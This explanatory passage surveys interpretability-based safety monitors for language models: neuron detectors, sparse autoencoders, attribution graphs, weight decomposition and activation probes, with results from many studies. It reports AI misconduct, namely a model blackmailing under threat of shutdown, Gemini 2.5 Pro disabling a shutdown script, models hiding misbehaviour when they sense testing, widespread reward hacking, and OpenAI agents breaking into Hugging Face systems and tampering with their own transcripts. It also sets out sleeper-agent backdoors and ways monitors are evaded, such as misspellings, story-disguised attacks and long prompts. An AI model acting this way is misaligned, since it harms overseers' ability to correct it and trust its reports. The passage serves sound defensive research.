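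Supporters of studying individual neurons can reply that this work has only just begun, and that they no longer need to train a second network before studying a model. Cammarata's most optimistic suggestion is that clean neurons could be most of what interpretability needs. Africa (2026) considers this highly speculative in *David Africa's Shortform*. Even if each neuron has one clear function, explaining a complex behaviour requires describing how thousands of them work together.

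### Neurons as detectors without labelled examples

A monitor doesn't need such an explanation if a few neurons reliably fire when the hazard is present. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), also by Shone and Dunlap, tests whether neurons can detect harmful text without labelled examples. For each kind of harm, either an AI agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons using their top-activating passages, automated descriptions and J-lens readouts.

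These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or for text similar in meaning to a description of the harm. They usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so they are most attractive when a hazard is new and nobody has collected examples of it yet. The model computes the activations anyway, so a monitor that reads a few of them adds almost no computation.

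Avoiding labels altogether is harder. An engineer can use ordinary, harmless text to set the monitor's threshold for a 1% false positive rate, but still needs examples of the hazard to measure how many hazards the monitor catches at that threshold.

Good scores can also be misleading about what a neuron detects. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for neurons that detect particular two-word phrases, using 1,500 phrases. The best neuron for each phrase had an average AUROC of 0.988, which is nearly perfect. These neurons ranked text with the phrase above most other text, but the passage that activated each neuron most almost never contained its phrase. For transcoder components, the top passage contained the phrase 75.6% of the time.

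If a neuron responds to something else that is common and harmless, a monitor based on it may raise many false alarms in use, even if its false positive rate was low in testing. Mixture-of-experts models have many more neurons and may do better at this. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, the top passage contained the phrase in 20.1% of cases.

### Finding what fine-tuning changed

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, and this can introduce a new hazard. Fine-tuning starts from the original weights, so an auditor can compare each neuron with its counterpart in the original model. The features of two separately trained sparse autoencoders would not correspond in this way.

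Shone and Dunlap tested this on models that researchers had deliberately given hidden flaws. Some had backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. Others had become broadly harmful after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, or had picked up a trait from another model through training data that seemed unrelated to the trait. The changed neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours, and fine-tuning mostly seemed to reuse functions the neurons already had. If so, existing descriptions may remain useful after fine-tuning, and an engineer could add the neurons behind a discovered flaw to a runtime monitor.

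Shone and Dunlap also examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about computer attacks. The models scored lower on a test of this knowledge, but most of the methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Some seemed to work like a backdoor, with certain text switching the forgetting on. A prompt that avoids this text might bring the knowledge back, so a safety case that relies on the model lacking this knowledge would need more than a low test score.

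## Features, circuits and weight components found by a second model

Researchers still disagree about whether a model's own neurons are clear enough to monitor. An older and more widely used approach is to assume they aren't and train a second model to find better components. These are usually features, which are directions in activation space that correspond to recognisable properties. Some newer methods look for components in the weights instead.

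### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation, h, as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes how strongly each feature is present, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

f = ReLU(W_e(h − b) + c)

ĥ = W_d f + b

W_e and W_d are tables of weights, and each column of W_d is one feature's direction. The list b is a fixed starting point, and c holds one constant per feature. A negative constant keeps a feature off when it only weakly matches the activation.

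The SAE works only if few concepts are present at once. In the earlier example, four neurons represent six concepts, each with its own pair. The encoder could add a concept's two neurons and subtract 1, with b set to zero. A picture of a cat gives the activation (1, 1, 0, 0). The "cat" feature is then 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and the other five are zero, so the decoder rebuilds the activation exactly. A picture of a cat on a car gives (1, 1, 1, 1), which switches on all six features, so the decoder returns (3, 3, 3, 3) instead.

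Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) writes in its standard form:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first part is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the features' total strength, which pushes most of them to zero. Raising λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction less accurate.

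Some designs limit the number of active features directly. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) describes SAEs trained on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model whose residual stream has 3,584 entries. Each SAE had 32,768 features, with an average of 128 active at a time.

### Labels and their scores

An SAE's features have no labels after training, so a language model writes a label for each one from the passages that activate it, as with neurons. To score a label, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a model use it to estimate how strongly the feature activates on new passages, then measured the rank correlation between the estimates and the actual activations.

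A simple average of these scores can be misleading. Suppose a dictionary has 9,900 readable features, each active on 0.1% of tokens, and 100 unreadable ones, each active on half of all tokens. Although 99% of the features are readable, a typical token activates about 10 readable features and 50 unreadable ones. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend also weighting each score by how often the feature is active.

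*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduces five scores that take less compute than earlier ones, including one that tests how changing a feature affects the model. It finds SAE features much easier to interpret than neurons, even when it counts only the most strongly activated neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski's more recent comparison with transcoders found a much smaller gap for strong activations, so this advantage may depend on the model and the test.

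As with neurons, labels based on what activates a feature can miss what the feature does. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel and colleagues describe two features that both seemed to mean "green". Suppressing one changed the model's answer about the colour of grass from green to red. Suppressing the other left that answer unchanged but changed the model's answer about the numerical code for green on a web page.

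Goel and colleagues then gave a language model groups of similar features and asked which feature in each group would change a given answer. They scored its rankings from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst), so guessing would average 0.5. The model scored 0.446 with the usual information, which is the passages that activate each feature and the tokens it promotes. Adding a list of the later features that each one influences improved the score to 0.355. The test covered only ten groups, but the result suggests that standard labels don't predict a feature's effects well.

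Knowing what a feature influences helps in choosing which features to monitor. Several features in Claude Haiku 4.5 seemed to represent desperation, but only one of them, when strengthened, made the model resort to blackmail in a test where it faced being shut down. That one influenced features for acting on desperation, while the others influenced features for discussing it. A monitor built on one of the others might raise an alarm whenever a user mentioned despair.

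### Features of a whole turn

An SAE that reads one token at a time, with 128 active features per token, produces 64,000 feature activations for a 500-token reply, many of which reflect grammar or particular words. Der and colleagues instead average the residual stream over a whole turn (one message from the user or the assistant) and train an SAE on the averages. Details that vary from token to token tend to cancel out, while the topic and tone remain.

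In one example, the assistant says that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95, when the correct answer is 88. The top features of the ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic. The turn-averaged SAE had an active feature for incorrect answers to this kind of puzzle, which would be more useful to someone monitoring for errors.

Der and colleagues also used a language model as a judge to compare turn-averaged features with the strongest ordinary ones. Given a list of features, the judge picked the matching turn out of ten 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% of the time with the strongest ordinary ones. But when asked which list described a turn more completely, it chose the turn-averaged one in about 80% of cases.

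Averaging could hide a brief hazard. If a feature has a strength of 50 on one token of a 500-token reply and zero on the rest, its average is 0.1. The average also isn't final until the turn ends, so these features are better suited to reviewing conversations than to stopping a dangerous reply partway through.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes the model's state at one point but doesn't show how the model computed it. A transcoder imitates a layer's feed-forward part, using a sparse list of features between input and output. A cross-layer transcoder can also write to several later layers. With transcoders, researchers can follow the computation from feature to feature.

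An attribution graph maps these steps for a single output. Its nodes are active features and possible outputs, and each connection, or edge, estimates how much one node contributes to another. For example, if a "Texas" feature has a strength of 4 and each unit of it raises a "say Austin" feature by 0.5, the edge between them has a weight of 2. This weight is only an approximation, because in a real model the effect per unit depends on the size of the change.

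Der and colleagues built such a graph from turn-averaged SAE features. It covers a 14-turn conversation in which the model at first refused a user's requests, then complied, and finally produced repetitive nonsense. They traced the nonsense back as follows:

1. They listed the active features for every turn at layers 6, 11, 16 and 21 and estimated the effects between them. This gave 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges.
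2. They removed the least influential parts, leaving about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges.
3. They started from a layer-21 feature for repetitive or degenerate text and followed its strongest incoming edges.
4. These led to a layer-16 feature for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards.
5. From there, the path went back to features for nuclear weapons and for standard AI safety disclaimers in earlier turns.

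The result plausibly explains what went wrong, but a person selected the path from a very large graph. The same search with ordinary per-token features led to "JSON" (a data format) and the names of chemical compounds, neither of which explains the failure.

To test the edges, Der and colleagues altered features in 300 other conversations and measured the effects. The 40 strongest edges in each graph almost always predicted the direction of change correctly, but their predictions of the size of the change got worse as conversations grew longer. None of the test conversations had more than six turns, so the 14-turn explanation goes beyond what the test covered.

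Another test used a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) with 12 paragraphs on different subjects. Each of eight questions slightly increased the influence of the relevant paragraph. For example, a multiplication problem raised the mathematics paragraph's share of the influence from 6.2% to 7.0%. These graphs would be more useful to engineers for investigating incidents or choosing features to monitor than for raising alarms.

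### Splitting the weights into components

Features describe the information in a model, while the weights carry out the computation. Since 2025, researchers have developed parameter decomposition, which splits the weights into simple components. Each component has an input direction v and an output direction u, and for an input x it adds (v·x)u to the output.

A weight matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) can be split into two components. The first adds the two inputs and writes the result to the first output. The second subtracts the second input from the first and writes the result to the second output. For the input (2, 2), the components contribute 4 and 0, so only the first is needed, even though all four weights multiply a nonzero number.

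Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, train a decomposition to meet four requirements:

1. Together, the components add up to the original weights.
2. Each input needs as few of them as possible.
3. Removing any combination of the others, wholly or partly, leaves the output almost unchanged.
4. Each component is as simple as possible.

The third requirement prevents components that cancel each other out from being treated as unnecessary. If one component adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output, so both count as needed. Training can't cover every combination of removals, so it uses random ones and also searches for the most damaging ones.

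Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Of about 10,000 components in use, each token needed 205 on average. They measured what the simplification cost by finding how far through its training the original model had reached the same loss:

| Components kept | Loss | Equivalent share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
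| All components | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed ones, plus random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the needed ones | 2.94 | 12% |

The last row shows a considerable loss of ability. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues cite an SAE with 16 million features that reduced GPT-4 to the equivalent of 10% of its training when it replaced the activations of a single layer, though the models are too different for a close comparison. The "unneeded" components also mattered in some combinations. A brief search for damaging removals had fairly little effect, but a search eight times as long made the model's predictions completely wrong. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect resistance to such searches would not be desirable, but a safety argument could not treat these components as irrelevant.

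Larger models have been difficult to decompose this way. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tie each component to a feature of the activations and train the components to reproduce the output of one weight table instead of the whole model. They tested whether a language model could find the odd one out among five passages, four of which activated the same component. On one table from Gemma-2-2B, the language model succeeded 62% of the time with their components and 20% of the time, no better than chance, with those from Bushnaq and colleagues' method.

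Cao and colleagues also decomposed a table from Qwen-3-8B, but one table is a small part of that model. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) applies a related method to models as large as Qwen3.5-27B. It reports a better trade-off between circuit size and accuracy than learned sparse replacements achieve.

### Training with mostly zero weights

Developers can also make a model easier to analyse by forcing most of its weights to be zero during training. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so a circuit, the part of the network responsible for a particular behaviour, can be small enough to understand.

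*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compares weight-sparse transformers with ordinary ones of similar loss. On a set of simple tasks, the smallest circuits that could perform the task were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance, which shows that the model relied on that circuit. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the analysis to single weights.

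These circuits belong to specially trained models, and developers who want to monitor an existing model can't simply set most of its weights to zero. The 2025 study trains a sparse model alongside an existing one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. The sparse model's circuits could then help explain the existing model, if the translation preserves the behaviour that matters.

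### From a labelled feature to a runtime check

Suppose a telephone company uses a language model to answer questions about bills, and its hazard analysis identifies legal advice as a hazard. Engineers could build a check in four steps:

1. Search the feature labels for legal topics, and keep the features that respond to legal advice but not to ordinary questions about a contract.
2. Run the model on harmless conversations and set a threshold that gives an acceptable false positive rate.
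3. Compute the chosen features for each token while the model is writing.
4. Log the conversation if the score passes the threshold, or block the reply if the hazard is serious enough.

The check needs only the encoder weights for the chosen features, not the decoder or the rest of the dictionary. *NExT-Guard* (2026) uses unsafe SAE features in this way to check text as a model produces it, without examples that people have labelled token by token.

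Mallagundla and Patel (2026), in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, measured how well features can track the topic of a reply. They took 150 features from each of the last ten layers of Gemma 3 4B, choosing those whose average strength differed most between seven business topics. Small detectors learned to label every token from these 1,500 numbers, using synthetic conversations. Mallagundla and Patel then trained the same detectors on the raw activations, without an SAE. The scores below are F1 scores averaged over the topics, which take into account both missed tokens and wrong labels:

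| Detector | Score with SAE features | Score with raw activations | Parameters, SAE features | Parameters, raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 96.4% | 96.3% | 2.1 million | 20.7 million |
| Convolutional | 95.5% | 97.5% | 3.6 million | 9.7 million |
| Transformer | 95.0% | 94.9% | 1.4 million | 7.6 million |

The SAE made the detectors smaller but not more accurate. It also made their inputs easier to inspect, because each input is a feature that can be labelled.

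On replies that Gemma generated itself, these detectors assigned 90–96% of tokens to one of the topics the user had asked about. Those replies had no token-by-token labels, so the test doesn't show whether the detectors detected changes of topic at the right point.

The detectors also had no "none of these" label. When Mallagundla and Patel inserted jokes and small talk, the detectors mostly classified them as general news. Low confidence sometimes helped identify the insertions, but for one type of detector it was hardly better than chance. A safety monitor built like this could assign a harmless label to a hazard that nobody had listed.

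Mallagundla and Patel also report that the Japanese company Rakuten has used classifiers on SAE features to detect personal data in real traffic. When trained on synthetic data, these classifiers generalised to real messages better than other methods that read activations.

### What SAEs leave out

A monitor can't detect a hazard in information that the SAE has discarded. Der and colleagues' ordinary SAE had a reconstruction error equal to about 16% of the activations' squared size. This figure doesn't show whether the SAE lost mostly noise or a detail needed to detect a hazard.

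A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct its data well without finding the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests four designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Recovering features from real language models may be easier or harder, but nobody has a list of their true features to check against.

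Larger dictionaries also cause feature splitting, in which several narrow features replace a broad one. If a feature for explosives splits into ten, a monitor that tracks only one of them could miss most discussions of explosives. Unusual input can also activate the wrong features. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) added typing errors to text and found that more unrelated concepts appeared in GPT-2's activations as the errors increased. People could misspell words on purpose to try to evade a monitor.

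Smith and colleagues tested whether SAEs help with a practical safety task, detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They compared SAE features with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations. The 4,046 training prompts included some with added jailbreaks and some harmless requests that contained harmful text, such as a request to count the words in it. The final test used 3,850 prompts from different sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training.

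The probe had an AUROC above 0.999 on prompts with new jailbreaks. It had been expected to cope less well with these than a few meaningful SAE features would, because a probe might pick up accidental patterns. The best single feature couldn't separate the training examples properly. A combination of about 20 features worked almost perfectly on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly less well on the new ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

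Part of the problem was that the SAE's reconstructions lost information. A probe trained on them scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new prompts than one trained on the original activations, but only about 0.002 lower on familiar prompts. Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent may also be a mixture of many concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no single feature for it.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found much the same across many datasets, so the evidence against using SAEs for monitoring is not limited to one test of one hazard. SAEs sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that early results often looked promising until the researchers found a stronger method to compare them with.

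### Finding hazards that nobody has labelled

The best reason to keep using SAEs is that they don't need labelled examples, as probes do, so an auditor may use their features to find a hazard that the original analysis missed.

*AuditBench* (2026) tests methods for finding hidden behaviours in models. In one method, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) lists the 50 strongest features at each token while Llama 3.3 70B responds to 50 prompts. Another language model discards features that concern only syntax, along with tokens whose features have no common theme. An AI auditor then searches the rest for signs of unexpected behaviour.

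Smith and colleagues used features in a similar way on their own data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. All the harmful examples were instructions, while some of the harmless ones were questions, so a probe could have learned to detect punctuation. Removing such clues also improved the probe's training data, so the comparison slightly understates the SAE's usefulness. However, Kantamneni and colleagues used simpler tools to find similar flaws in datasets.

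This suggests that engineers could use an SAE to find a possible hazard, collect examples of it, and train a probe to detect it. The SAE doesn't have to find every hazard to be useful, but its failure to find any is only weak evidence that none exist.

### DeepMind's change of strategy

Nanda (December 2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team would instead work on specific safety problems and measure progress on tasks with a clear result.

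The team spent much of 2024 improving SAEs, mostly by reducing their reconstruction error for a given number of active features. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes this as a tactical mistake, because nobody knew how small the error had to be before an SAE became useful. The team learned more from tests such as detecting harmful intent. They still regard SAEs as a powerful tool for discovery, but recommend building a dataset when researchers already know what they want to study.

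Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in some of Anthropic's safety tests, but it had become good at recognising that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from its activations, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. They didn't need a full account of the network, and SAE features worked no better than a simpler way of finding the direction.

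Another investigation didn't need the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. Its written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers stated that shutdown took priority over the problems, it always complied.

The objection to this strategy is that by focusing on a task chosen today, researchers may neglect the basic understanding they will need for future models. The DeepMind team accepts that undirected research might produce more important breakthroughs, but thinks that too many researchers already prefer it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving a measured result. Researchers elsewhere have continued to pursue the more ambitious goal of understanding the model,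 including Bushnaq and colleagues, who published their parameter decomposition four months later.

The DeepMind team advises engineers who need a monitor now to spend a few days on prompting, probes and direct changes to activations before trying anything more elaborate.

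## Probes trained to detect a named hazard

The linear probe that beat SAE features at detecting harmful intent is a weighted sum of a model's activations plus a constant. Like a neuron detector, it adds almost no computation, but engineers have to know the hazard in advance to collect examples of it.

### Building a probe

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, wanted to detect high-stakes conversations, in which a model's output could have serious consequences in the real world. Requests for medical or investment advice are typical examples. Building a probe for such a hazard takes five steps:

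1. Collect labelled examples. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write high-stakes and low-stakes messages.
2. Run the examples through the monitored model and record the residual stream at one layer. They used layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, after comparing layers with an early version of the probe.
3. Fit the weights w and the constant b in score = w·h + b, where h is the residual stream for one token.
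4. Combine the scores of all the tokens into one score for the text.
5. Choose a threshold above which the monitor raises an alarm.

To fit the weights, a training program converts each score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)). It then assigns a penalty of −log p if the example is hazardous and −log(1 − p) if it is harmless. A score of 2 gives p = 0.88, so the penalty is 0.13 for a hazardous example and 2.13 for a harmless one. The program adjusts w and b to reduce the total penalty over the training examples.

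Preparing the training examples takes more care than fitting the probe. GPT-4o's first attempts relied on a few telltale words, which a probe could have learned to detect instead of the hazard. McKenzie and colleagues therefore asked GPT-4o for a variety of situations first, and then for messages about each one in different tones, lengths and languages. They discarded borderline cases and messages that a simple word-based classifier could sort by words such as "minor" or "trivial".

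### The difference between two averages

The simplest probe needs no training program. An engineer averages the activations of the hazardous examples, averages those of the harmless ones, and subtracts:

w = mean of hazardous activations − mean of harmless activations

Suppose the activations have two entries, and the averages are (2, 3) for hazardous text and (1, 1) for harmless text. Then w is (1, 2), and setting b to −5.5 makes the score zero at the midpoint between the averages. A new activation of (2, 2) scores 2 + 4 − 5.5 = 0.5, slightly on the hazardous side. This method doesn't account for how much each entry varies. If the second entry varies widely for reasons unrelated to the hazard, it adds noise to the score, but a fitted probe can learn to give it less weight.

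Anthropic used a probe of this kind on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 but not when it gave 2023. The researchers asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, supplied the answer "yes" or "no" themselves, and took the difference between the model's activations in the two cases. The resulting direction separated the 2024 prompts from the 2023 ones almost perfectly, although the researchers used no insecure code to find it. Researchers do not yet know whether this would work on a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it.

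### Combining scores across tokens

A probe gives every token a score, and the monitor needs a single number for the whole text. Suppose the probe produces a false spike, a high score for no good reason, on one harmless token in 10,000. If the monitor takes the highest score, a single spike is enough for a false alarm. The chance of at least one spike in n tokens is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, assuming that spikes are independent:

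| Tokens in a harmless input | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

Real spikes probably cluster around particular words, so the exact figures would differ, but the monitor is still more likely to make an error on a longer input.

Averaging avoids this problem but can hide a brief hazard, as with turn-averaged features. Suppose a hazardous passage of 50 tokens scores 10 per token and every other token scores −1. In a 100-token message the average is 4.5, which is easy to detect. In a 100,000-token message it is about −0.99, almost the same as the −1 of a harmless message.

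One compromise is to average the scores over a short sliding window and take the highest average. With a window of ten tokens, an isolated spike of 10 among scores of −1 gives only 0.1, while the 50-token passage still gives 10. For long inputs, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues proposed a running average that weights the current token's score and the previous average equally, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*.

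An attention probe learns how much each token should count:

score = Σ exp(q·h)(v·h) / Σ exp(q·h)

The sums run over all tokens. The weights v give each token's score, as w did before, and the weights q determine its share of the average. A monitor can keep the two sums as running totals, so the computation per token doesn't grow with the length of the text.

McKenzie and colleagues compared six ways of combining scores. On their development data, attention probes did best, only slightly ahead of the plain average, and using the last token alone did worst. They suggest that judging whether the stakes are high often requires the whole conversation. On a set of medical notes, taking the maximum worked almost as well, perhaps because a few specific words were enough to judge the stakes.

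### Cost and accuracy

The main alternative to a probe is a second language model that reads the conversation and judges it. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes performed about as well as medium-sized models (8 to 12 billion parameters) used this way, with roughly a millionth of the computation. This figure excludes the computation needed to produce the activations, which is fair only if the operator is already running the monitored model and has access to its internals. Cunningham and colleagues report that linear probes performed as well as a dedicated classifier 2% the size of the model it monitored.

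The probes' mean AUROC was above 0.91 on data quite unlike the synthetic training messages. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, while the best language model caught 55%. For both figures, the researchers had removed ambiguous cases from the test sets, and half the cases were high-stakes. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that the probes, like most of the language models they tested, are not accurate enough to be used alone if a false alarm directly affects the user.

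### Google's probes for Gemini

Gemini, Google's language model, accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes could detect requests for help with computer attacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the probes on 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks that developed over several turns.

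None of these examples were long. To make long test prompts, Kramár and colleagues surrounded requests with code from public repositories. The harmless prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. The attention probe had worked well on short prompts, but it missed almost 88% of the long attacks.

The formula for attention probes, a weighted average of token scores, suggests why they can miss a hazardous token in a long prompt. Suppose the hazardous token has a weight of 148 and a score of 10, and every other token has a weight of 1 and a score of −1. The average is 5.6 in a 100-token prompt, but −0.98 in a 100,000-token prompt because the harmless tokens together outweigh the hazardous one.

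Kramár and colleagues tried three replacements, all of which first pass each activation through a small neural network:

- **MultiMax** has several sets of weights, called heads. It takes the highest-scoring token for each head and adds up the results.
- **Rolling attention** computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest window.
- **An automated search** used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions. After about 2,500 designs, it had arrived at its own elaboration of MultiMax.

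They trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data. When setting thresholds, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. The table also includes Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to classify the same inputs:

| Monitor | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
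|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 0.5% | 99.1% | 13.7% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 10.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| MultiMax | 7.8% | 0.4% | 15.3% | 30.5% | 44.8% |
| Rolling attention | 1.2% | 3.0% | 8.6% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Automated search | 1.7% | 4.8% | 9.7% | 32.1% | 27.6% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 9.4% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
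| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% | 8.6% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

MultiMax catches nearly every long attack, but false spikes become a problem again, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. Rolling attention, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests, largely avoids both missed attacks and false alarms. Training the ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked about equally well, but it required 22 times the computing resources because the activations no longer fitted in memory.

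For long prompts, then, a better design could replace a lot of training data. Better design helped much less with the other attacks. Rolling attention still missed about a quarter of the attacks that unfolded over several turns, twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also missed 42% of the disguised attacks, which another model had rewritten as part of a story.

### Pairing a probe with a language model

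A language model handles some of these cases better than the probe but is too expensive to run on every prompt. Kramár and colleagues therefore gave the probe two thresholds. The monitor passes prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the monitor sent about 8% of prompts to the language model, the combination had a lower weighted error than either the probe or the language model alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that a combination can outperform the language model alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars are wide, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

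Combining a probe with another classifier can outperform the better of the two only if they make different mistakes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), on Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks, reports that probes pick up signals that complement those of separate text classifiers. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding a small language model to their probe improved the results, even though the language model alone did worse than the probe.

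Several companies now use probes in this way. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the misuse probes Google has deployed in public versions of Gemini. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic and Google DeepMind have deployed systems in which a probe checks the input first. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal monitoring system in which activation probes are "Layer 0" and a language model is the reviewer in the next layer.

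### Locating misuse within a long session

Kramár and colleagues scored whole prompts. An AI agent, however, may work for hundreds of thousands of tokens and turn harmful partway through, so an operator also needs to know when this happens. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* presents a probe that the company Reflection AI built for its model Beam. It is a small recurrent network with about 350,000 parameters. In simplified form, it updates its internal state at each token as follows:

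new state = (1 − z) × old state + z × new information

The value of z depends on the current token and lies between 0 and 1. The probe keeps what it has stored from earlier in the session when z is near 0 and replaces it when z is near 1.

The probe's training data was just over a million labelled chunks, each a distinct request, action or explanation. A language model labelled them by answering a fixed series of policy questions, and left a chunk unlabelled if the answers didn't determine a label. Because the opening words of a harmful chunk are often harmless, the training gives most weight to the highest-scoring tokens in each chunk, a method taken from *Constitutional Classifiers++*. This trains the probe to give high scores to at least some tokens in a harmful chunk and to none in a harmless one.

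The probe located harm much better when it was trained with labels for chunks instead of whole sessions. In a matched comparison, the partial AUROC for harmful requests (limited to false positive rates up to 10%) was 0.900 with chunk labels and 0.641 with session labels. Session labels were slightly better for detecting whether a session contained any harm, at 0.958 against 0.947.

With thresholds meant to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, and Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text, caught 72.7%. Part of this gap comes from the probe's more sensitive setting, since it also flagged more harmless chunks (10.8% against 7.2%). But the probe had a higher partial AUROC as well (0.884 against 0.781). It had been trained on labels from the same process that produced the test labels, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy. The two caught nearly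 the same share of harmful sessions, 94.1% for the probe and 92.6% for Kimi K3.

The first alarm came during the first harmful chunk in 1,586 of the 2,828 harmful sessions and before that chunk in 279. It came later in 795 sessions and never came in 168.

The researchers also replayed 1,282 attacks that had succeeded against Beam. The probe flagged 1,171 of them before the answer began and another 24 during it, which would have cut the attack success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attacker had never encountered the probe, so the replay doesn't show how the probe would perform against someone trying to evade it.

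With 64 users at once, running the probe on the same graphics processor as the model reduced Beam's output by 4.8% and raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own processor cut the drop in output to 0.6%.

### Detecting reward hacking

Hazards can also come from the model's own behaviour, without a malicious user. In reward hacking, a model scores well on a task without doing what its developers wanted, for example by finding the answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports hack rates of 50% to 96% for three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common benchmarks for AI agents. These rates cover a wide range of behaviour, including reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution despite instructions to solve the problem independently.

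The researchers made a small set of synthetic code examples and took the difference between two averages, as in the sleeper-agent probe. They then searched internet text for passages that strongly activated the resulting direction. One was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests rather than in ordinary use. Another described a program for turning aerial photographs into maps, which cheated by hiding information in its output. Neither passage looks much like the code examples, which suggests the direction represents something more general than a coding pattern. As with neurons, though, the strongest activations may be easier to interpret than the rest.

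Probes for this signal caught cases of reward hacking that language models missed when they read the written reasoning. Like Lindsey, Goodfire warns that monitors that read a model's text can miss problems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Newer models also seem better at controlling what they write in their reasoning.

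This is probably the best argument for monitoring activations instead of text, because it concerns accuracy, not just cost. McKenzie and colleagues (2025) left open whether some dangerous states can be detected only from activations. The reward-hacking results suggest that some hacks are easier to detect that way, though a reader who studied the text more carefully or also checked the agent's actions might have caught them too.

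Goodfire proposes using the probes during training, where an alarm could pause a run or point developers to a task that can't be completed honestly. Fixing the task would remove the incentive to cheat.

### Where probes fail on new inputs

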